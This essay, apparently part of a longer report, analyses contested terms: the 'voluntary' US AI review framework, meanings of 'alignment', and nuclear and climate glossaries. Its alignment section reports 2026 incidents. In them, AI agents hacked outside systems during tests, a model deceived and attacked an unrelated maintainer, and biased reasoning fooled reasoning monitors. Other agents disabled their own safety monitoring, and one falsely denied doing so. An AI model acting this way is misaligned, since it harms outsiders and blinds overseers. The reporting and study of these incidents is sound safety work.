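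Within weeks, many observers had stopped accepting that the framework was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was licensing in practice. Think tanks with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

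The timing complicates this argument, because the White House did not complete the framework until August and neither company can have been subject to its final terms in June. The Commerce Department relied on a separate power over exports, and OpenAI was responding to a request. These cases show that the government can restrict a release by other means, but not that it punishes companies that decline a review.

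Even so, companies have good reason to treat the review as more than optional. A lab deciding whether to take part knows that the same government recently made a competitor withdraw two models. The best evidence against the licensing view would be a lab that declined the review and released a powerful model without trouble. But the framework is unpublished, so it is hard for outsiders to find out who has refused and what happened next. Axios calls the wider pattern a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

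### Anthropic's leaked bill

A statute could replace this informal pressure with a defined power. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be a much stricter test than the government had to meet in June, but companies would at least know what it was. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

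The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this clause was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The scope of such a clause can matter more than anything else in a bill, since a broad version could end California's power to enforce companies' frameworks, while a narrow one might leave SB 53 intact. It is unclear from Anthropic's admission whether the clause was carelessly drafted or was an opening negotiating position. The leak exposed the problem while Anthropic could still fix it by editing a draft, whereas OpenAI did not acknowledge the ambiguity in its own clause until that clause had become relevant.

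### Misreadings and convenient readings

The disagreement over "voluntary" is about how the government uses its other powers. There is little sign that anyone misunderstood the word. The drafters added an explicit disclaimer, and critics put "voluntary" in quotation marks because they understood the claim but did not believe it. A shared definition would not have changed what happened to Anthropic's models.

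Google's case is also weak evidence of a misreading. Google used the "experimental" label from the start, so it did not invent the category as an excuse after people complained. But there is no evidence from before the release that it understood "deploying" in the Seoul text to exclude experimental models. A shared definition would not have settled when the report was due either. Commercial haste explains the delay at least as well, and OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool earlier that year.

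The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the most plausible candidate for a translation failure. If OpenAI's account is true, its staff and outside readers had understood the same clause differently for months without noticing. The difference also affected a decision, because the critics' reading would have required stronger safeguards before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary published in April 2025, ten months before the release, read the clause as the critics later did. But it added the word "probably", so at least one careful reader had already seen some room for doubt.

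But OpenAI's reading was also convenient for the company, which published it only when it needed it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that such rules create "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, and such pressure can influence people acting in good faith. Outsiders would need OpenAI's drafts of the clause, or records of how its safety advisers interpreted it before February 2026, to tell an honest misreading from a convenient one. A lawsuit under SB 53 might reveal those documents.

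## "Alignment": developers' intent, public values and the 2026 agent incidents

The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment, but whether a model is misaligned depends on what it is supposed to be aligned with. Researchers usually mean aligned with its developers' intentions, but product teams, critics and governments use the word differently. The choice of words became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. Companies, evaluators and state officials then had to decide what kind of failure this was.

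### What a model can be aligned with

In the technical sense given in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned model can therefore still make an honest mistake. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines alignment more strictly, as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". A model that makes an honest mistake could fail that test. The definition leaves open whose intention counts, which is awkward when one organisation trains a model and another tests it.

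Companies that sell chatbots often use "alignment" to mean the training that makes the chatbots useful and inoffensive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) described an assistant aligned with human values as helpful, honest and harmless.

Other writers use "alignment" to mean agreement with the values of society, or of the people a system affects. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) defines AI safety as the study of how to build systems aligned with human values, particularly those of the people "whom the system is meant to serve".

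Governments also set requirements for what models produce, and developers can meet them with much the same training. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Both sets of rules apply to a model's output, regardless of its objectives.

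An invented example shows how these meanings differ. A large landlord commissions a chatbot to handle tenants' complaints and asks the developer to keep repair costs down. Version A is polite and says nothing false, but mentions a tenant's right to compensation only if the tenant asks. Version B ignores the landlord's instruction and tells every tenant about this right.

| Aligned with | Version A | Version B |
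|---|---|---|
| The intentions of the developer and landlord | Yes | No |
| The idea of a helpful, inoffensive product | Mostly | Yes |
| The values of the tenants | No | Yes |
| A rule of political neutrality | Yes, if it gives both sides on rent control | Yes, on the same condition |

If the developer retrained version B to follow the instruction, it would become more aligned in Christiano's sense and worse for the tenants.

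### Aligned with whom?

Critics of the technical meaning ask whose wishes a model is supposed to follow. Dobbe and colleagues think that much work on "value alignment" assumes human values already exist in a definite form, so a machine could learn them from enough evidence. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where an answer exists but the system does not know it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on any standard, so there is nothing yet to learn.

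The landlord's chatbot could face both. It could ask tenants whether they prefer a quick repair to a rent reduction, but no survey of preferences would reveal how to divide the cost of old plumbing fairly between landlord and tenants if the two sides have never settled it. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for options that matter about equally but can't be ranked on a common scale. Chang wrote about one person deciding, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that the choice becomes political when several groups with different interests and unequal power have to decide. They want developers to give affected people ways to object, and to treat dissent as evidence that the design needs changing.

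The technical reply is that developers need a reliable way to give a model an aim before it matters who chooses that aim. Without one, a parliament's choice is as likely to fail as a company's.

The 2026 incidents support this reply. No one involved wanted Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI in a simulation. They added a section to the model's summary of its earlier work, telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. More public deliberation about values would not have helped, because everyone already agreed that the model should not attack.

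But control does not really come before the choice of values, because a developer has to train a model towards something. Whoever writes the examples and rates the answers is already making that choice. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the technical and moral parts of the problem are interrelated for this kind of reason. Better control also helps whoever holds it, as version A shows.

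The critics propose asking affected people, but this does not settle which groups count or what to do when they disagree. Public authorities may also choose values that the critics dislike. The American order and the Chinese measures are both official answers to the question "aligned with whom?", though probably not the ones rights groups hoped for. The question was still relevant to the maintainer, who had no say in whether UK AISI should run such tests on the live internet. Either perfect control of the model or a different decision about the test would have protected the maintainer.

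### Anthropic's three descriptions

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test runs, reported three incidents on 30 July and added a fourth in September. It described the incidents in three different ways over six weeks.

Anthropic's July post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the test machines connected. The company said the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and "did what their evaluation asked". On this account, they were aligned with the task but wrong about their surroundings.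 But Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of "ideal behavior".

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational security failure and two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also asked outside testers to phrase limits in their prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a model that notices a false claim may doubt everything else it has been told.

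On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and called the problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident, without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

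The new description implied a different remedy. Training has to correct biased reasoning, whereas accurate prompts and a sealed network would have been most of the remedy if false beliefs had caused the attacks. Biased reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks, and hypothesised that newer models reasoned less selectively because of changes to its training.

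### What others called the incidents

UK AISI's case was separate from Anthropic's four. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so it could not blame a mistaken connection. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, called the event a "security incident" and the agents' conduct, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, "unsanctioned". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and accepted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defined unsanctioned actions as those "beyond the intended scope of the evaluation". The term marks a breach of permission but does not explain it. Anthropic also used a moral term, calling the deception of the maintainer "a severe form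 of dishonesty".

METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI case. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) called the case a "hacking incident" and referred more generally to "misalignment incidents". METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. It also found that many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so its account includes an operational cause too. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI also had some influence over how the report described the incident. METR disclosed that it had edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI, but it stood by its conclusions.

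OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). One of the investigators behind the METR report used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it "might be the last one we get". The phrase can reassure people, because a warning shot does little damage, or alarm them, because something worse usually follows. In October OpenAI described two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported OpenAI's suggestion that this might be "benign" over-persistence. One of the agents had falsely denied what it did, which is hard to reconcile with "benign", and OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

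State officials focused on the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about a "security breach". It said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although METR described internal tests that used several models. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general said OpenAI had "endangered the public" (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In the suit, the state also calls the company a "public nuisance" and its safety claims deceptive (ABC 10 News San Diego, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). In American law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The state also accuses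 OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

| Who used it | Wording | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | "Operational failure" | Test machines left online by mistake | Sealed networks, accurate prompts |
| UK AISI, August | "Unsanctioned" action | Agents exceeding their permission | Explicit limits, monitoring |
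| METR, August | "Misalignment incidents" | Agents pursuing aims their developer did not intend | Independent investigation of the causes |
| Anthropic, September | "Biased reasoning", "recklessness" | Tendencies that training produced or failed to remove | Different training, new tests before release |
| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | "Warning shot" | A trend likely to continue | Preparation for worse incidents |
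| OpenAI, October | "Benign" over-persistence | Too much of a useful trait | Modest adjustments |
| California, November | "Endangered the public" | A company without adequate safeguards | Court orders, legal liability |

Journalists and security firms described the incidents in their own terms. Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described agents that "went 'rogue'", which suggests a rebellion. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, so "rogue" fits them poorly. It fits the OpenAI case somewhat better, since those agents worked together without permission and researched ways to tamper with their own records. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, had called the OpenAI break-in "more of a containment story than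 an attacker story".

Several of these descriptions can be true of the same event. A properly sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company believes, but a better-behaved model would have stopped even with the network open. Containment alone is a doubtful remedy, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

The word "incident" can also mislead, because it suggests something exceptional. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The problem therefore recurred across runs and affected models from more than one company. The low rates for newer Claude models are harder to interpret, because these models more often suspected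 that they were in an alignment test. Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

### An audit of psychological words

California's wording requires no theory of what a model believes or wants. Lasser-Chere and colleagues, who introduced the idea of the counterfeit boundary object, want more rules to work that way. They argue that words such as "values", "memory" and "trust" carry six assumptions about people that do not hold for AI agents.

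| What the words assume about people | How this misleads those who oversee agents | A proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous self gathers experience and answers for its choices | They treat an agent's record as evidence of character | "Retrieved context" for "memory" |
| Behaviour reveals inner states | They trust output that sounds caring | "Behavioral dispositions" for "values" |
| Experience brings maturity | They give a more capable model more freedom | "Parametric updating" for "learning" |
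| Values depend on a body that makes people hesitate | They expect an agent to resist a bad order | "Structurally ungrounded compliance" for "obedience" |
| Consistent conduct shows stable character | They extend trust to unfamiliar conditions | "Performance-based reliability" for "trustworthiness" |
| Accountability requires understanding | They blame the agent, so no person answers for the harm | "Output selection" for "decision" |

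The full list has 37 entries, of which 23 are borrowed terms and 14 are replacements. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also turned the six assumptions into questions for checking a document, and tried them on the EU AI Act. They object to four groups of provisions:

- Article 5 bans systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They think this directs enforcement towards what the system intended, when it should look at the system's effects and at who configured it.
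- The Act regulates "emotion recognition" although one of its own recitals doubts the scientific basis. In their view, such systems sort images and sounds into cultural categories and do not detect feelings.
- Article 14 requires human overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations. They think this treats oversight as one mind understanding another.
- In Article 15, they read "consistently" and "lifecycle" as the language of character and biography.

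The audit overstates how far the Act describes AI systems in psychological terms. Article 5 applies if a system has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that the software intended anything. Lasser-Chere and colleagues themselves quote a passage under which a company need not intend harm either. Article 14 refers to a human's understanding of the system, much as a crane operator has to understand what the crane can lift. "Lifecycle" is a common engineering term that does not imply a product has a life history.

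The point about emotion recognition is stronger, because the term can make readers think the technology works. But the proposed substitute, "biometric pattern classification", would also describe a fingerprint reader. Legislators wanted to restrict attempts to infer people's feelings at work and school, and the substitute doesn't mention feelings.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues call their work a conceptual analysis rather than an empirical study, so neither the audit nor their Microsoft example establishes a causal effect. They claim that vocabulary affects which remedies people notice. Anthropic's July post partly supports this claim, because in it the company attributed the attacks to false belief and emphasised containment and prompts. But Anthropic also promised more training, and it began a deeper investigation while its first description was still in place.

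### Do psychological words predict behaviour?

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well. For example, a chess player who assumes that a computer "wants" to protect its queen will predict its moves far better than someone who tries to trace its circuits.

The follow-up experiments allow a rough test of this. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. If a mistaken belief about permission explained the attack, correcting that belief should have made attacks less frequent. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the attack rate dropped significantly.

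The same kind of explanation failed for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. "Motivated reasoning", also a psychological term, explained the behaviour better. It predicts errors that favour continuing the task. The researchers checked the models' answers for 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

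Psychological explanations can therefore be wrong, but experiments can show when they are. The explanation "output selection" is less likely to be wrong, mainly because it predicts so little that it would have been true whether Mythos 5 attacked or stopped.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues are more convincing about self-reports. They call an agent's explanation of its own conduct a "post-hoc mirage" and want auditors to rely on independent records. Anthropic's retraction illustrates the risk, since the company had relied on what the model wrote about its beliefs. Yet a complete ban on such evidence would go too far. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify a model's written reasoning, but they found it crucial to understanding the incident. They sensibly compared it with what the model did.

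### Was "alignment" misunderstood?

The different meanings of "alignment" were public well before 2026. Dobbe and colleagues set out the technical meaning in 2021 to criticise it, and Gabriel had discussed both sides a year earlier. The organisations that investigated the break-ins also understood one another. UK AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts, discussed their findings and published on the same day. A customer might take "aligned" in a company's publicity to mean that a product serves the public's values, but none of these works documents a case where that reading changed a decision.

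Some decisions did depend on what counted as an alignment failure. Anthropic added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness after it began treating both as alignment failures. California's lawsuit probably does not depend on what "alignment" means, because its claims, as reported, concern safeguards, public danger and deception.

Anthropic more likely changed its wording because of new evidence than because of confusion over a term. Commercial interests may have influenced the first version, since "operational failure" is less damaging to a company that sells the model. But Anthropic blamed the pressure to disclose quickly, and it corrected itself within weeks. State attorneys general also have reason to prefer wording that suggests a company is liable.

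The clearest misunderstanding was about something more basic, the open internet connection, which Anthropic attributed to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", a company called Irregular. Both organisations were evidently mistaken about the arrangements, and real companies suffered break-ins as a result. That comes close to a translation failure. But Anthropic does not identify in its post any word or instruction that the two read differently, and it also calls the fault a misconfiguration, so the cause may have been a setting that nobody checked.

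## Shared technical languages in nuclear policy, climate science and cybersecurity

Differences over what a word means are harder to catch than a mix-up over whether a test machine is online, which a checklist can prevent. People in nuclear policy, climate science and cybersecurity have spent decades trying to catch them, and have produced two nuclear glossaries, a scale for nuclear accidents, a table that matches words such as "likely" to percentages, a catalogue of software flaws and a formula for scoring those flaws. Some of these tools work very well. Others have had little effect, or work for the experts who built them but not for the people who read the results.

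### American and Chinese scientists write a dictionary

By 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years to discuss nuclear weapons. Even with interpreters and some bilingual members, they often found that the two sides understood a correctly translated term differently. They decided to write a joint glossary, and the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in 2008 with about 1,000 terms.

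The Chinese group drew up the first list. The two sides exchanged drafts by email, met twice in Beijing and had experts in both countries review the text. They sorted the terms into three kinds:

- Most terms had an obvious equivalent in the other language, so the glossary simply pairs them.
- Some terms had a single meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other. The scientists agreed on a common definition for each of these and printed it in both languages.
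- Other terms had several meanings even within one language. The scientists usually agreed on a translation but printed more than one definition.

"Tactical nuclear weapon" is one of the third kind. One definition covers weapons for striking important targets at campaign or tactical depth. Another covers weapons for use on the battlefield, such as nuclear artillery shells. A third sets a limit of 300 kilometres, with the proviso that a strategic bomb can also serve tactical purposes. Two diplomats who agreed to limit "tactical" weapons might therefore have different weapons in mind, and they would learn this from the entry. "Nuclear weapon" itself needed four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009).

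When the scientists could not agree on a meaning, they tried to make sure each side understood the other's usage. Lasser-Chere and colleagues set the same condition for a genuine boundary object, which is that people know their readings differ. The scientists also took definitions from existing sources where they could, preferring international documents, then government ones. That probably made agreement easier, because neither side had to accept wording the other had just invented.

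One of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace", or *shashoujian*. American analysts used it for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, for example in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese side at first dismissed it as American jargon and wanted to leave it out, but gave way when they learned that a former Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, had used it in a speech. The published entry defines it as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly and as a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment. The two sides settled the dispute by including the term without mentioning Taiwan or the American theory.

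The glossary translates some important political terms without defining them. It pairs "disarmament" with *caijun*, "arms control" with *junbei kongzhi* and "crisis stability" with *weiji wendingxing*. A translation alone is not enough, because *caijun*, for example, literally means cutting armed forces, which need not involve giving up any type of weapon completely.

Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the American committee, told Physics Today that the process had been "enormously useful" because the discussions revealed ambiguities in the translations. His comment is good evidence that the scientists learned something by writing the glossary, but much weaker evidence that an official who looks up a word in it will learn the same thing.

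### The five nuclear powers' glossary

The National Academies credit the 2008 project with leading to a second glossary, this time by governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) dates the agreement to write a glossary to a London conference in 2009. According to a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the glossary was meant to make consultation among the five more efficient.

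The five set up the working group in 2011, and China led it. They published the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) in April 2015, shortly before a conference to review the treaty. The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), has entries in English, Chinese, French and Russian. Its English foreword refers to "60 new terms", while its Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total. Both may be right, because the volume is short enough to contain only new terms.

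The group worked by consensus, so any one government could keep out a word or definition. Much of what remained is technical. Entries near the start of the 2022 edition include "detonator", "high explosive" and "reentry vehicle", which few diplomats are likely to dispute. A more political entry, "de-target", means not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime.

According to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University, listed some of the missing words that year. He said that Americans see a threat where an actor has both the ability and the intention to harm them, while China regards any potentially dangerous situation as a "security challenge", whatever the other side intends. His example was an American warhead designed to penetrate underground bunkers. The United States considered it a response to North Korea and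 therefore no threat to China. China counted it as a security challenge because it thought the warhead made nuclear war more likely.

Li also mentioned "deterrence" and "compellence", which the 2008 glossary does define. Deterrence prevents an action through fear of the consequences, while compellence uses a threat to force an opponent to act or to stop something already under way. Li said the two can be hard to tell apart in a real conflict. Suppose one country begins a conventional attack and the other threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the attack stops. The defender would probably call this deterrence, but by the glossary's definition it is compellence. A definition cannot settle such a case if the two countries disagree about when the conflict began.

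Acheson (2015), of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, criticized the five-power glossary in *Credible, effective, legal, and moral*, writing that the nuclear powers had spent five years on it "instead of the actions they actually committed to in 2010". Other critics told the European Leadership Network that the first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and lacked disarmament vocabulary. One described the effort as "adding insult to injury" for countries without nuclear weapons.

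An official from one of the five answered that the idea came from treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, where the two sides needed to bring their interpretations closer together. The official didn't consider it a weakness to borrow definitions, since all five governments had now accepted them. This is a fair defence of the method, because a treaty on dismantling warheads would need an agreed meaning of "dismantlement". The 2022 edition has one, which includes physically separating the high explosives from the nuclear material.

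The critics have a stronger case about what the glossary was supposed to achieve. The foreword to the 2022 edition calls it an important step in carrying out Action 5 of a plan that the treaty's members adopted in 2010, and quotes the last item in Action 5, which is about transparency and mutual confidence. The first item calls for rapid movement towards reducing the world's nuclear stockpile. The five governments were therefore presenting progress on the easiest item. But this does not prove that the glossary replaced disarmament, because the governments might not have disarmed without it either. The 2015 conference also ended without an agreed final document, though SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, attributes the final breakdown to a dispute about the Middle East.

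According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status, does not change the meaning of any term in a treaty or national law, and does not commit anyone to a position in future talks. These disclaimers probably made agreement possible. They also mean that a government faces no consequences for ignoring the glossary, and a diplomat can accept a definition and later use the word differently.

A summit in Beijing in May 2026 showed that the glossaries do little to prevent ambiguity when politicians find it useful. The American and Chinese governments announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The 2008 glossary has an entry for "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, found that the two governments meant different things by it. The White House emphasised trade and reduced tension and did not mention Taiwan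 in its fact sheet. The Chinese foreign minister linked the phrase to respect for China's "core interests", and Chinese officials called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Better definitions would not have helped, because each government gained from a phrase it could explain in its own way at home.

The two countries also had little regular work in which to practise a common language. According to CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the US Defense Department spent about $5 million over 15 years on a semi-official nuclear dialogue with China. The department stopped funding it in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and China had not agreed to official talks.

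### A scale for nuclear accidents

People living near a damaged reactor need to know quickly how serious the accident is, without having to clarify terms as diplomats can. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster. It has seven levels, and each is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

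| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | – |
| 1 | Anomaly | – |

Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety measures. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. Three Mile Island reached level 5 mainly because its reactor core was badly damaged, although little radiation escaped.

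For a large release, the rater converts each radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. The conversion multiplies caesium-137 by 40, because it stays in the environment much longer. In April 2011 two Japanese authorities published different estimates for Fukushima, in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity:

- Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency: 130,000 of iodine + 40 × 6,000 of caesium = 370,000
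- Nuclear Safety Commission: 150,000 of iodine + 40 × 12,000 of caesium = 630,000

The second total is 70% higher than the first, but the disagreement did not affect the rating because both are far above the several tens of thousands of terabecquerels at which Level 7 begins. Broad categories are useful because experts can agree on the level before they agree on the amount.

The scale was less useful for informing the public during the accident. Japan gave the accident a provisional rating of 4 on 12 March, the day after the tsunami, raised it to 5 on 18 March and went straight to 7 on 12 April. The French nuclear regulator had rated it 6 within days. Someone following the news could easily have mistaken the April jump for a sudden deterioration, though most of the release had happened in March.

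Part of the delay came from uncertainty, since nobody could inspect the reactors. But the country where an accident happens assigns the official rating, and its government has reason to be cautious about bad news. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains the rules and the manual but does not overrule a country's rating. The scale also stops at 7. By the Japanese estimates, Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, 8 to 14 times as much as Fukushima, so a longer scale would probably have put the two accidents about a level apart.

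### "Likely" in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a different audience in mind. Its authors summarise thousands of studies for governments, and they need to indicate how sure they are of each finding. Before its 2001 report, the scientists Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance that urged authors to use words of uncertainty consistently. The panel now uses fixed ranges:

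| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use intermediate terms such as "extremely likely", which means a probability of at least 95%. For findings where a probability would be misleading, a separate "confidence" scale rates the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

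The ranges overlap, so something that is virtually certain is also, strictly speaking, likely. In the 2001 report on physical science, the ranges did not overlap, and "likely" meant 66–90%. Someone who reads reports from different years therefore needs to know which table applies. DeSmog, a website that covers climate disinformation, misreported the table in the 2007 report, giving the upper limit for "exceptionally unlikely" as 5% when it was 1%.

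The likelihood terms defined by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) let experts who know the definitions see how scientific judgement has strengthened. In 2001 the panel judged that human activity had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Disputes go through several rounds of expert and government review. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to defend the science.

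Review does not catch everything. The 2007 report on the effects of climate change called the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high". The panel later withdrew the claim, which lacked proper evidence. In 2010 a review by the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, found that some authors had expressed high confidence in vague or poorly supported statements. The panel revised its guidance that year. Misusing the vocabulary had brought the authors public embarrassment and closer checks.

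Readers are another matter. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested them in an experiment that they published in 2009. Participants read sentences from the 2007 report and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind, giving a lowest, a best and a highest figure. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* describes the four groups:

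1. A control group saw only the sentences.
2. A second group could consult the panel's table of terms at any time.
3. Two further groups saw a numerical range printed beside each term. The ranges were wider for one group than for the other.

Participants' estimates differed significantly from the panel's meanings, even in the group that could look at the panel's table of definitions. The estimates matched better when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself.

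Readers generally interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the probability scale than intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public gave "very likely" a mean probability of 62%, although the panel uses it to mean more than 90%. In a later American study, Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

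The largest test, published in 2014, used 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. The results were very similar everywhere. Readers took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term improved their estimates and helped them tell the terms apart.

The average answer was 62%, but a typical reader may have chosen a different number. Someone who misjudges a probability of 95% can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so even random mistakes pull the average down, which may explain some of the drift towards the middle. The drift is still harmful, and the case for printing the numbers is just as strong, because printing them would reduce random mistakes as well.

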